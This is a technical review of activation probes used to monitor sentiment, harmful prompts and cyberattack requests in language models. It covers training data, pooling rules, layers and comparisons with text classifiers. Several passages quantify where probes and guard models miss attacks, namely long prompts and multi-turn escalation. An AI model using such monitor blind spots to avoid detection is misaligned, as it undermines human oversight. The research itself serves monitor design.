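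The number of examples a probe needs depends on how varied the texts are. Checkervarty trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction, using 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. With detailed generation prompts, cutting the training set from 590 to 80 conversations reduced AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and 0.055 for harmful replies, but by 0.076 to 0.208 for instruction-following.

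The reason was not that each kind of instruction failure was harder to learn. For any single kind of conversation, 7 to 17 examples typically gave half of the possible improvement, whichever property the probe detected. But high-stakes examples of one kind also taught the probe about the others, while examples of one instruction failure, such as an unjustified refusal, helped little with another, such as contradicting a source. Checkervarty turns this into a rule of thumb:

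R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds of text, T is the average AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others, and R is the number of examples needed for a mixed set divided by the number needed for a single kind. If a company's texts are reviews, emails, support chats and social media posts, and a sentiment probe transfers between them with an AUROC of 0.9, then R is 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 1.6. The rule is accurate only to within a factor of two or three, and Checkervarty did not test it on sentiment.

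Sometimes the cases to detect are rare, as hostile replies from a polite chatbot would be. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on very few positive examples. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) worked better than using only as many negatives as positives. For the five best probes, AUROC rose by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 0.093 and 0.034, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain almost disappeared. On text messages, which the spam probes had not seen in training, the extra negatives slightly reduced recall.

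Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more positive examples based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to detect GPT-4o-mini's style. The paper's title overstates its evidence, because spam is an easy concept for a language model and the researchers excluded examples that the model itself misjudged.

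### Training on text the model did not write

Training text is off-policy if the monitored model didn't write it. This is normal for input tone, since users write the messages the probe will score. For output tone and active emotion concepts, the model's own replies are the natural training material, but builders often use another model's replies because it is easier to get examples of both classes that way.

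Several results suggest that probes are less accurate on real text when they are trained on generated text instead of real text. In Checkervarty's study, probes trained on real examples of the right kind of conversation reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on generated examples of the same kind levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96 as more examples were added. The real examples came from public datasets, not from the monitored model, so this gap concerns how realistic the training text was rather than whether the monitored model wrote it.

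*How Much is Left?* (2026) found a more extreme gap for a property very different from sentiment, the number of tokens remaining in a reply. Probes trained on synthetic tasks beat a simple baseline on natural text in none of 22 tests, while probes trained on natural text beat it on synthetic tasks in 10 of 18.

McKenzie and colleagues first trained probes only on GPT-4o's texts, then improved them markedly with 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. For output tone, it is therefore sensible to start with generated replies and then add labelled replies from the deployed model.

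### Combining token scores

The next step is to run the texts through the model, in the same chat format as live conversations, and store the activations. The builder then needs a rule for combining many tokens into one score. If s(t) is the projection of token t's activation a(t) onto the probe's direction, the main options for a text of n tokens are:

| Method | Score for the text | When it fails |
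|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of s(1) to s(n) | A short outburst in a long text |
| Maximum | Largest s(t) | A single misleading token |
| Last token | s(n) | Information that the model has not carried to the end |
| Rolling mean | Largest average over k neighbouring tokens | Evidence scattered across the text |
| Attention | Sum of α(t) × (v · a(t)) | A short outburst in a very long text |

An attention probe learns two directions, v for the score and q for the weights. The weights α(t) are the softmax of q · a(t), so they add up to one.

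Suppose that ordinary tokens score −1 and each token of a ten-token insult scores 3. In the attention probe, q · a(t) is 2 for the insult's tokens and 0 for the rest. One harmless text contains one stray word that the probe wrongly scores as part of an insult. With a threshold of 0, the monitor should flag the texts in the first two columns but not the last.

| Method | Insult in 100 tokens | Insult in 1,000 tokens | Stray word in 1,000 tokens |
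|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.60 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Rolling mean, k = 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | −0.60 |
| Attention | 0.80 | −0.72 | −0.97 |

The attention probe detects the insult in the short text because the insult's ten tokens receive 45% of the weight. In the longer text, their share falls to 7% because the weight is also spread over 990 ordinary tokens.

Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemini when they trained probes for cyberattack requests on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. The mean probe missed 99% of the long attacks and the attention probe missed 88%. One probe based on maximums missed none but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Their preferred design computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless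 long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources to train. The choice of architecture mattered over 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 random starting points for training.

For short texts with a single sentiment, a probe on the last token is often enough. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested probes on GPT-4o with about 10,000 movie reviews, and last-token probes did best. But McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on high-stakes conversations, which depend on details throughout the text. Last-token probes did consistently poorly, and probes based on the mean or on attention did best.

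Tillman and Mossing also found that max-pooling reduced accuracy, but unlike the maximum in the tables above, their version took the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens before applying the probe. Two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) then give (3, 3), which matches neither. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) supports the explanation that combining tokens this way lowers accuracy, with results on detecting false answers. Max-pooling did worse than the mean in 9 of 12 settings on raw activations, but better in all 12 when a small network processed each token first. The best rule can also vary between similar tasks. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in company texts, and max-pooling worked best for social and governance content.

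An operator can also add a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and probe its last token. Tillman and Mossing call this prompted probing and found that it generally needed the fewest training examples. It is suitable for detecting the tone of an input or output, but not an active emotion concept, because the question gives the model a different task from the one the operator wants to observe.

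### Choosing a layer

Most researchers choose a layer between 40% and 75% of the way through the model. Tillman and Mossing found that a layer about 75% of the way through was best in GPT-4o. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a layer at about 44% in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. That layer's AUROC, averaged over three concepts including sentiment, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

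These results are compatible because accuracy tends to rise through the early layers and then level off. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) shows this for sentiment in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In the 32-layer LLaDA, accuracy was 86.4% at layer 0, 95.5% at layer 14, 98.1% at layer 23 and 97.9% at layer 31. A builder who avoids the early layers, where the model may not yet have processed negation, will probably lose little accuracy by missing the exact peak.

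The usual way to choose is cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in this way, using only their synthetic training data. Khan and colleagues wanted a layer that worked on two datasets, Reddit comments and conversations about emotional events. They first averaged each emotion's AUROC over neighbouring layers, then computed

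S = 0.7 × (lower of the two mean AUROCs) + 0.3 × (lower of the two 25th percentiles)

The percentile term lowers the score of a layer that handles most emotions well but a few badly. A layer with means of 0.90 and 0.80 on the two datasets, and percentiles of 0.85 and 0.70, would score 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.77. Because the score uses the weaker dataset, excellent results on Reddit comments can't offset poor ones on conversations.

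### Fitting a direction

With one activation per text, the simplest direction to compute is the difference of means:

w = (average for negative texts) − (average for positive texts)

Logistic regression instead estimates the probability p that a text is negative and adjusts w and the bias b to reduce a loss:

p = σ(w · a + b)

loss = −ln(p) for a negative text, and −ln(1 − p) for a positive one

The loss is small when the probe gives the right class a high probability. Suppose four texts each have an activation of two numbers. The first number depends on sentiment, and the second depends mostly on something irrelevant, such as the text's length. The average activation is (2, 3) for the negative texts and (1, 2) for the positive ones, so the difference of means is (1, 1).

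| Text | Activation | Projection on (1, 1) | p with w = (1, 1), b = −4 | p with w = (4, 0), b = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | (2, 5) | 7 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Negative | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Positive | (1, 4) | 5 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Positive | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The difference of means gives the irrelevant number as much weight as the useful one, so it ranks a positive text above a negative one. Its average loss is 0.68. Weights of (4, 0) classify all four texts correctly and reduce the loss to 0.13, so logistic regression moves towards weights like these. Larger weights such as (8, 0) would lower the loss further without changing the ranking, so builders add a penalty on large weights. The penalty also limits overfitting when there are thousands of entries and only a few hundred texts.

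Sadeghi and Becker studied a range of directions between the two approaches:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (difference of means)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means, while a small λ gives less weight to whatever varies a lot among texts of the same class. In the example, the within-class variance is 0 for the first number and 8 for the second. With λ = 1, the formula divides the two differences by 1 and 9, giving (1, 0.11), which ranks all four texts correctly.

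On Yelp reviews and on true and false answers to questions, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89, while the best adjusted directions reached 0.96 to 0.98. Sadeghi and Becker did not train logistic regression probes, but under standard assumptions these would approach the same direction given enough data. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means, so a direction that works well for detection does not necessarily work well for steering.

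### The emotion-vector recipe

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors from differences of means, with an extra step to deal with irrelevant variation:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.
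3. They ran the stories through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions, which removes what the stories have in common.
5. They ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, applied PCA to the activations and kept enough of the leading directions to explain 50% of the variance.
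6. They removed those directions from every emotion vector.

Using the same topics for every emotion keeps the vector for "sad" from representing a sad topic, such as funerals, instead of the emotion. Most of the analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the vectors reflect the emotion relevant to the words that come next.

If u₁, u₂ and so on are the neutral directions, each of length 1, the last step is

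v(clean) = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − …

In the four-text example, neutral texts would also vary mainly in the second number, so u₁ would be (0, 1). Removing this direction from (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), which separates the classes perfectly. This step has much the same effect as the covariance adjustment, but it needs only neutral text and removes the unwanted directions entirely instead of shrinking them. If a neutral direction also carries some sentiment information, the step removes that too.

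In Claude, this denoising smoothed out some fluctuations between tokens, but the main findings also held without it. Denoising had a much larger effect in the two Qwen2.5 models that Khan and colleagues tested. They computed vectors for eight emotions from 7,417 Reddit comments and the neutral directions from 12,810 others. Denoising raised the mean AUROC across layers and emotions from 0.616 to 0.883 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the 3-billion-parameter model.

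At the chosen layers, a single direction explained 99.74% of the neutral variance in the smaller model and 99.12% in the larger one. In the smaller model, the standard deviation of activations along that direction was therefore about 20 times that along all the others combined. An emotion vector that pointed even slightly in that direction would give scores that mostly reflected irrelevant variation.

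Denoising did not consistently improve sentiment probes trained on the eight emotion scores. Logistic regression can probably cancel variation that all eight scores share by weighting some positively and others negatively. Denoising is therefore most useful when an operator uses an emotion vector's projection directly as the score.

Others have had to fill in some details of the method. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used a reconstructed set of neutral transcripts, because Anthropic had not published the original. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) repeated the full design on Google's Gemma 2, with 205,200 new stories and 500 neutral dialogues. Claude wrote these stories too, so they were off-policy for Gemma. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used only nine stories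 per emotion and 40 neutral ones. That may be enough to study how emotions are arranged, but a monitor has the harder task of scoring individual texts correctly.

### Validating on other data

A probe should pass a test on texts it did not see in training, but passing is only a minimum requirement if those texts come from the same source as the training texts. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which applies the recipe to simulated legal disputes, tested vectors for 23 emotions on 40 new stories per emotion. On average, the right emotion ranked 3.9th, against 12th by chance. This shows that the vectors can distinguish emotions in stories of that kind, but not that they would work on customers' emails.

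Sofroniew and colleagues showed how misleading such a test can be. They trained a logistic regression probe on five types of dialogue to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, including hidden emotions. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the dialogue type, compared with 7% by chance. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the scores were very low overall, and even the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. The probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. In the same check, the highest-scoring passages for the story-based vectors clearly matched their emotions. An operator can check a new probe this way by running it on a few thousand unlabelled conversations and reading the fifty with the highest scores.

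## Comparing accuracy with text classifiers

A probe can pass all these checks and still be less accurate than an ordinary text classifier. To choose between them, an operator has to run both on the same texts, and small differences in the set-up can change which one scores higher.

### A fair comparison

Suppose the bank from the earlier example has 2,000 labelled customer messages. It trains a probe on 1,600 of them and uses the other 400 to compare the probe with a ready-made classifier for film reviews. If the probe is more accurate, that may be just because it was trained on the bank's messages and the classifier wasn't. For a fair test, the bank should fine-tune the classifier on the same 1,600 labelled messages.

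Both monitors also need the same text. When a customer writes "Great, thanks" after a third failed refund, the activations at those words can reflect the failed refunds. A classifier that receives only the last message will probably score it as positive, so the bank should give it the whole conversation. The timing should match too, because a classifier that scores a finished reply has more information than a probe that forecasts the reply's tone before the first word.

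The text classifier should also be one the bank might use. TF-IDF is too weak to be the only baseline. A bank would fine-tune an encoder or a small language model if it had 1,600 labels, or write a careful prompt for a large language model if it had none. Of the studies below, McKenzie and colleagues' comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it concerns high-stakes requests rather than sentiment.

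### Sentiment in two Qwen models

Khan and colleagues compared several ways of getting a sentiment label from the same model. They used the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and two datasets, SST-2 and the positive and negative tweets from the TweetEval benchmark.

| Accuracy (%) | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B | TweetEval, 0.5B | TweetEval, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, worst and best of four prompts | 85.8–89.4 | 79.2–87.8 | 77.3–82.7 | 78.0–81.6 |
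| More probable label | 89.3 | 81.0 | 85.9 | 89.8 |
| Margin with a learned cut-off | 89.1 | 91.3 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Probe on eight emotion scores | 81.9 | 79.1 | 88.7 | 90.7 |
| Probe on the full activation | 89.1 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Margin plus emotion scores | 90.2 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 94.0 |

All the TweetEval figures come from the same 6,347 tweets. But the SST-2 figures come from different samples, with 872 sentences for the probes and 5,000 or more for the other methods, so differences of a point or two on SST-2 mean little.

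The margin is the log-probability of the answer "positive" minus that of "negative". Picking the more probable label puts the cut-off at zero, which works badly if the model leans towards one answer. For example, a model that leans towards "negative" might give a mildly positive review a margin of −0.4 and a mildly negative one −2.0. A cut-off of zero would label both reviews negative, while a cut-off of −1 would label both correctly.

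Logistic regression on this single number can do little more than move the cut-off, yet it raised the larger model's accuracy on SST-2 from 81.0% to 91.3%, the same as the probe on the full activation. The model's output therefore already contained the information needed for this gain of about ten points. Someone who compared the probe only with the model's plain answer would have attributed the gain to the activations.

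On TweetEval, the full-activation probe beat the margin classifier by 5.8 points in the smaller model and 1.0 in the larger one. Part of this lead may come from training data, since the probe was trained on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the margin classifier on about 14,000. But the smaller model probably also encodes more about sentiment than its answers express. If so, a probe's advantage over a prompt should shrink as models improve, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

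The eight emotion scores come from the emotion vectors described earlier. They contain a good deal of sentiment information, since probes on random directions reached only 53% to 63% accuracy. But probes on the emotion scores were less accurate than probes on the full activation, by about 3 points on tweets and 7 to 12 points on film reviews. The gap may be larger on film reviews because reviewers often judge a film without expressing an emotion, as in "a dull, lifeless script".

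### From tweets and film reviews to Amazon

Adding the emotion scores to the margin improved accuracy on tweets, by over six points in the smaller model. To test whether such gains carry over, Khan and colleagues applied the classifiers, without retraining, to 20,000 Amazon product reviews, half of them positive. The table gives the gain in percentage points over the margin alone.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0.5B | 3B |
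|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | +1.04 | +0.10 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | +1.58 | +0.04 |
| TweetEval | TweetEval | +6.26 | +1.55 |
| TweetEval | Amazon | +0.52 | −0.30 |

Most of the gain from the emotion scores on tweets was specific to tweets. In the larger model, the gain from SST-2 training was too small to distinguish from zero, and the classifier trained on tweets did slightly but measurably worse with the emotion scores than without them.

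All four emotion-based classifiers beat Qwen's plain choice of label on Amazon, by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. But much of the larger model's improvement again came from moving the cut-off. With SST-2 training, its accuracy rose from 94.1% to 95.9% while its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.9888 to 0.9874, so the classifier divided the reviews at a better point but ranked them no better.

Khan and colleagues did not run the full-activation probes on Amazon reviews, so it is unknown how well their most accurate probes would transfer. They also did not train a separate text classifier, but Di Palma and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison on SST-2. Their fine-tuned encoder and best Llama probe both scored about 96%, nearly five points above the best Qwen probe. With 872 sentences, chance can account for only about two points of that gap. So on short film reviews, a good encoder beats a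 probe on a small chatbot and roughly ties with a probe on a medium-sized one.

Llama did somewhat worse with a plain instruction than with a probe, but it is an old and fairly small model. A current large model with a well-chosen prompt would probably do better. Scores on the full TweetEval benchmark are not comparable with the 93.5% above because the benchmark includes neutral tweets, which make the task harder.

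### Written answers and numerical scores

How researchers collect a model's answer can matter as much as whether they use a probe or a prompt. With the first of the four prompts, the larger Qwen model's written answers were right for 78.4% of the tweets, while the label it gave the higher probability was right for 89.8%. The two tests differ in more than one way, and Khan and colleagues caution against comparing them directly. Still, a written answer counts as wrong if it is neither "positive" nor "negative", whereas comparing the two labels' probabilities always gives a usable answer.

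In *Beyond Generative Decoding*, Wen and Tan (2026) tested this more directly with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes text, video and audio. Their main dataset, CMU-MOSI, consists of 2,199 short clips of people giving opinions on YouTube, each with a human rating from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). One version of the system uses a small network to turn the last token's final-layer activation into a rating, while the other has the model write the rating as text.

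| Result on CMU-MOSI | Rating from activations | Written rating, no training | Written rating, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (points on the scale) | 0.667 | 1.443 | 1.521 |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.824 | 0.491 | 0.197 |
| Positive or negative correct (%) | 85.4 | 73.3 | 58.2 |

Both trained versions used the same model, clips and training method. Without training, 2.8% of the written ratings could not be parsed as numbers.

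Wen and Tan attribute the gap to the training signal. If the correct rating is 1.50, a model that learns to write numbers gets roughly the same penalty for "1.40" as for "1.90", because both are the wrong text. A numerical output gets a penalty in proportion to its error. This is plausible but doesn't explain why training made the written ratings worse than no training at all. The training set-up may have been a poor fit for that version, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

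The activation version is also closer to a fine-tuned classifier than to a typical monitoring probe. Wen and Tan trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights alone but adds small trainable matrices that change its activations. A company could not do this to a working chatbot without affecting its replies. The activation version's best run had an average error of 0.551, compared with 0.681 for the best earlier system in their comparison.

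Video and audio contributed little. With the same training budget, a version that used only the transcripts had a lower average error (0.552) than the full version (0.667). The practical lesson that a language model fine-tuned for sentiment should output a number directly, instead of writing it as text, therefore applies to text classifiers as much as to probes.

### How many labels are available

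Most comparisons with strong text classifiers concern properties other than sentiment. An early one, *Activation Monitoring* (Patel and Wang, 2024), studied harmful model outputs and found simple probes competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy, false-positive rate and generalisation to new data. Later results are more mixed, partly because the studies use very different numbers of labelled examples.

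Tillman and Mossing varied the number of training examples within one study. They trained probes on GPT-4o's activations to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o a yes-or-no question about each text and used the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No", which requires no labels. This difference is a better baseline than the written answer. It was hard to outperform when the probes had few training examples, but they could outperform it given enough.

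Labelled examples help a prompted model less than they help a probe or a fine-tuned classifier. Tillman and Mossing found that adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to GPT-4o's prompt did not improve its answers, and for harassment and violence, more examples tended to make them worse. A probe or a fine-tuned classifier can learn from thousands of examples exactly where an operator draws the line between, say, a blunt message and a hostile one, which is difficult to convey in a prompt.

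The probes had an especially large advantage in detecting wrong factual answers. GPT-4o had answered questions from a dataset designed to be difficult for it, and the text alone gave little indication of which answers were wrong. Sentiment is usually visible in the text, so activations can help less.

Tillman and Mossing also combined a probe's score with GPT-4o's answer. On each task, the combination did only about as well as the better of the two. Khan and colleagues found similar results on Amazon reviews, at least for the larger Qwen model.

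Text classifiers do not always have the advantage when labels are scarce. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes and fine-tuned language models on varying amounts of the same synthetic data about high-stakes situations. The probes needed about as many examples as a fine-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters and fewer than a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion. A simple probe on the mean activation did best with the smallest training sets. With only a few dozen labels, an operator might therefore do better by prompting a model or training a simple probe than by fine-tuning a model.

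### How strong the text classifier is

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) report some of the most favourable results for probes. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the activations of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They tested a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of activation entries, and a polynomial probe, which also uses products of entries. Products let the probe capture cases where two entries indicate harm only when both are high, which a weighted sum can't do. The table compares the probes with prompted language models and guard models on the test set of WildGuardMix, a collection that includes many prompts written to evade detection.

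| Monitor | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Polynomial probe | 88.5 |
| Linear probe | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 86.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | 83.2 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 76.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 69.9 |

The linear probe ranks above Llama Guard despite having only 5,377 parameters. But it was trained on about 69,000 labelled prompts from the same collection, and Oldfield and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the text classifiers on them. They also put little effort into the prompt. The guard models had learned other definitions of harm, so some of their errors are probably disagreements about what counts as harmful. The comparison shows that a probe trained on an operator's own labels can beat an off-the-shelf guard, but not that activations are better than text.

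McKenzie and colleagues gave the text classifiers a better chance to perform well. They fine-tuned several language models on the same synthetic examples they used to train the probes. For the prompted models, they chose among four prompts using separate development data. They then tested everything on six datasets that they hadn't used to train the probes or the fine-tuned models.

The paper's attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC of 0.916. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama did better, and so did Llama-3.3-70B itself when prompted. The paper gives two averages for the prompted model, 0.929 and 0.970, both above the probe's. The probe beat several other classifiers, including all the 1-billion-parameter models and a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Gemma's result may reflect poor training settings, since a smaller fine-tuned model beat it. The probe also beat a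 TF-IDF classifier by a wide margin.

When McKenzie and colleagues added labelled examples from the test settings to the probes' training data, the probes overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. They did not give the fine-tuned models these examples, so this part of the study does not compare probes and fine-tuned models on equal training data. With the same examples, the fine-tuned models might have improved as much or more.

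Tillman and Mossing also did not include fine-tuned models in their comparison. They report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly outperformed their best probes on harassment and violence. They also made little effort to improve their prompts and did not let GPT-4o reason before it answered. Some of their probes beat prompting without extra data, while those of McKenzie and colleagues needed it. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this difference partly to their own careful choice of prompts.

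### When the test texts differ from the training texts

The other reason McKenzie and colleagues give is that their test data differed more from their training data. Tillman and Mossing mostly tested probes on texts from the same source as the training data, while McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic messages from GPT-4o and tested on medical notes, chatbot conversations and other texts from outside sources. Prompted models aren't trained for the task, so a larger difference between training and test data mainly hurts probes and fine-tuned classifiers.

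A text classifier's accuracy on data similar to its training data can be misleading. McKenzie and colleagues cleaned their synthetic data with a word-count classifier that reached 88.9% accuracy on the synthetic messages. But the related TF-IDF classifier did much worse than the attention probe on the outside datasets, where giveaway words were less reliable.

The probes' results also varied widely between the outside datasets. On one set of prompts written to provoke harmful replies, they clearly beat every text classifier except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On a mental-health dataset, they did worse than almost all of the classifiers. That dataset is the closest of the six to this report's subject, because it comes from a collection for sentiment analysis. McKenzie and colleagues could not explain the poor result, and because they were measuring stakes rather than sentiment, the result is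 only a reason for caution.

Even a test set from the same collection as the training data can be harder than expected. Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe on Gemma, at its best-performing layer, had an F1 of 97.8% on prompts held out from the training portion of WildGuardMix but only 88.0% on the official test portion. An operator relying on the first figure would have expected about a fifth of the errors that occurred.

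Oldfield and colleagues also tested the probes on other datasets without retraining. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot, the linear probe's F1 was only 46.3%. They attribute the low score mainly to different definitions of harm. For example, the probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat labels as harmless.

But much of the drop has a simpler cause, which is that only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic. The linear probe caught 78.7% of these and flagged 12.5% of the rest. If half the prompts had been toxic, the same two rates would have given

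precision = 0.787 / (0.787 + 0.125) ≈ 0.86

F1 = 2 × 0.86 × 0.787 / (0.86 + 0.787) ≈ 0.82

A company that balances its sentiment test set between furious and ordinary messages will measure a much higher F1 than it gets on real traffic, where furious messages are rare. It should compare monitors on the real mix of messages, or use recall and the false-positive rate, which do not depend on the mix.

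### Long prompts and conversations

Real texts can also differ from training texts in length. Kramár and colleagues compared probes for cyberattack requests with three prompted Gemini 2.5 models. Flash-Lite is the smallest, Flash is the model that the probes monitor, and Pro is the largest. The window probe in the table is their preferred ten-token design, described earlier. None of these probes was trained on long prompts, which here are mostly computer code and can run to about a million tokens.

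| Error rate (%) | Mean probe | Window probe | Flash-Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 27.4 | 13.5 | 20.9 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 55.4 | 6.1 | 13.4 |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Weighted error over all tests | 6.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

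Some text classifiers also did worse on long prompts. Flash-Lite missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones. The window probe missed fewer long attacks than any of the three language models but flagged slightly more harmless prompts.

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. Flash and Pro have a lower weighted error than every probe. One probe has a weighted error of 2.5% in the results table, higher than either model's, although the paper's text says it outperformed all the language models. The uncertainty is large enough that another test set could easily change the order of the best probes, Flash and Pro. The best probes' advantage over the mean probe is much clearer.

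For a company that monitors sentiment in support chats, the multi-turn attacks may be the most relevant part of the comparison. These conversations start harmlessly and become malicious step by step, much as a customer's irritation can build over several messages. The window probe missed about twice as many of them as Flash did, even though its training data included such conversations. Its short windows are probably poorly suited to evidence that accumulates over a conversation. A company whose customers usually get angry gradually should therefore include slowly worsening conversations of realistic length in its test set.

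## Testing robustness to changed and adversarial wording

Even a realistic test set contains each complaint in only one wording. The bank's next customer may make the same complaint with slang or a typo. To test robustness, evaluators edit texts and compare the monitor's scores before and after. The score should stay about the same when an edit changes the wording but keeps the meaning, and it should move when a small change in wording alters the meaning.

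| Original | Edited | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| You charged me twice. | u charged me 2 times | Same score |
| You charged me twice. | I've been billed two times for this. | Same score |
| The refund was helpful. | The refund was not helpful. | More negative |
| I waited 2 minutes for a reply. | I waited 90 minutes for a reply. | More negative |

A monitor has to keep its score steady when a message is paraphrased and change it when an edit reverses the meaning. It needs to be tested on both, because a monitor that scored every message 0.5 would pass the paraphrase test but miss every reversal, while one that reacted strongly to any edit would catch every reversal but fail on paraphrases.

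### Changing only a number

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote user messages from the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", varying only the dose, from safe to dangerous. They measured the activations of Claude's emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant" and found that they changed with the dose. The researchers conclude that the vectors track the meaning of a prompt rather than its surface words or numbers.

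A word-list classifier fails this test because no dose is on its list. A TF-IDF classifier could pass only if its training texts included the same numbers. A fine-tuned encoder or a prompted language model might well pass, but the researchers tried neither. The test is therefore evidence that emotion vectors detect more than emotional words, but it does not show that a probe is better than a good text classifier.

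A score that rose whenever a number in the text got larger would also pass the Tylenol test. A bank using the method should therefore include cases where the larger number is good news, such as "You refunded £5 of the £500" and "You refunded £495 of the £500".

A score that rises with the dose suits a monitor for alarming situations, but not one for the tone of users' messages.

### Negation

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a framework for testing language software with edits such as swapping in synonyms or adding negation. Many later tests follow its approach, and negation still causes errors.

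In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) edited about 200 short reviews and ran them through DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned on SST-2. The classifier kept its label for 100% of the texts after synonym replacement, 98.5% after typos and 96.5% after changes in word order. When they added a negation, it switched its label for only 28.5%.

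The experiment probably exaggerates the contrast because the edits followed simple rules. The synonym rule used a fixed list of words, so a review with none of those words may have passed unchanged. The negation rule inserted a "not" from a template, which doesn't always reverse a review's overall sentiment. For example, "The plot was not good, but I loved every minute" is still positive. No human checked the new labels, so some of the 71.5% counted as failures may have been correct.

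Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, avoided this problem by having people check the edits. GPT-4o made minimal changes to test examples from six tasks, including sentiment analysis. For the sentiment texts, four annotators then labelled each edited version without seeing the original label, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases. They measured robustness with

U = 100 × (average of |m − o|)

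Here o is 1 if the model was right about the original text and 0 if it was wrong, and m is the same for the edited text. Suppose editing 100 texts turns 12 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 7 points, but U is 17 because the edits changed whether the model was right on 17 texts.

The models ranged from fine-tuned BERT to GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Across the tasks, natural edits such as a change of style hurt performance more than scrambled letters did, and negation was especially harmful. On sentiment, all the models struggled with negation and with added evaluative words, such as "coldly" in "She coldly turns her down". Larger models were more robust than smaller ones, but only to surface-level edits.

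Prompted language models can also fail on other small edits. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 86% to 94% of the unedited texts correctly. Edits involving time were among the hardest. GPT-4o made 8 errors in 50 on them, and Gemini made 13. Both models are old, so current ones may do better.
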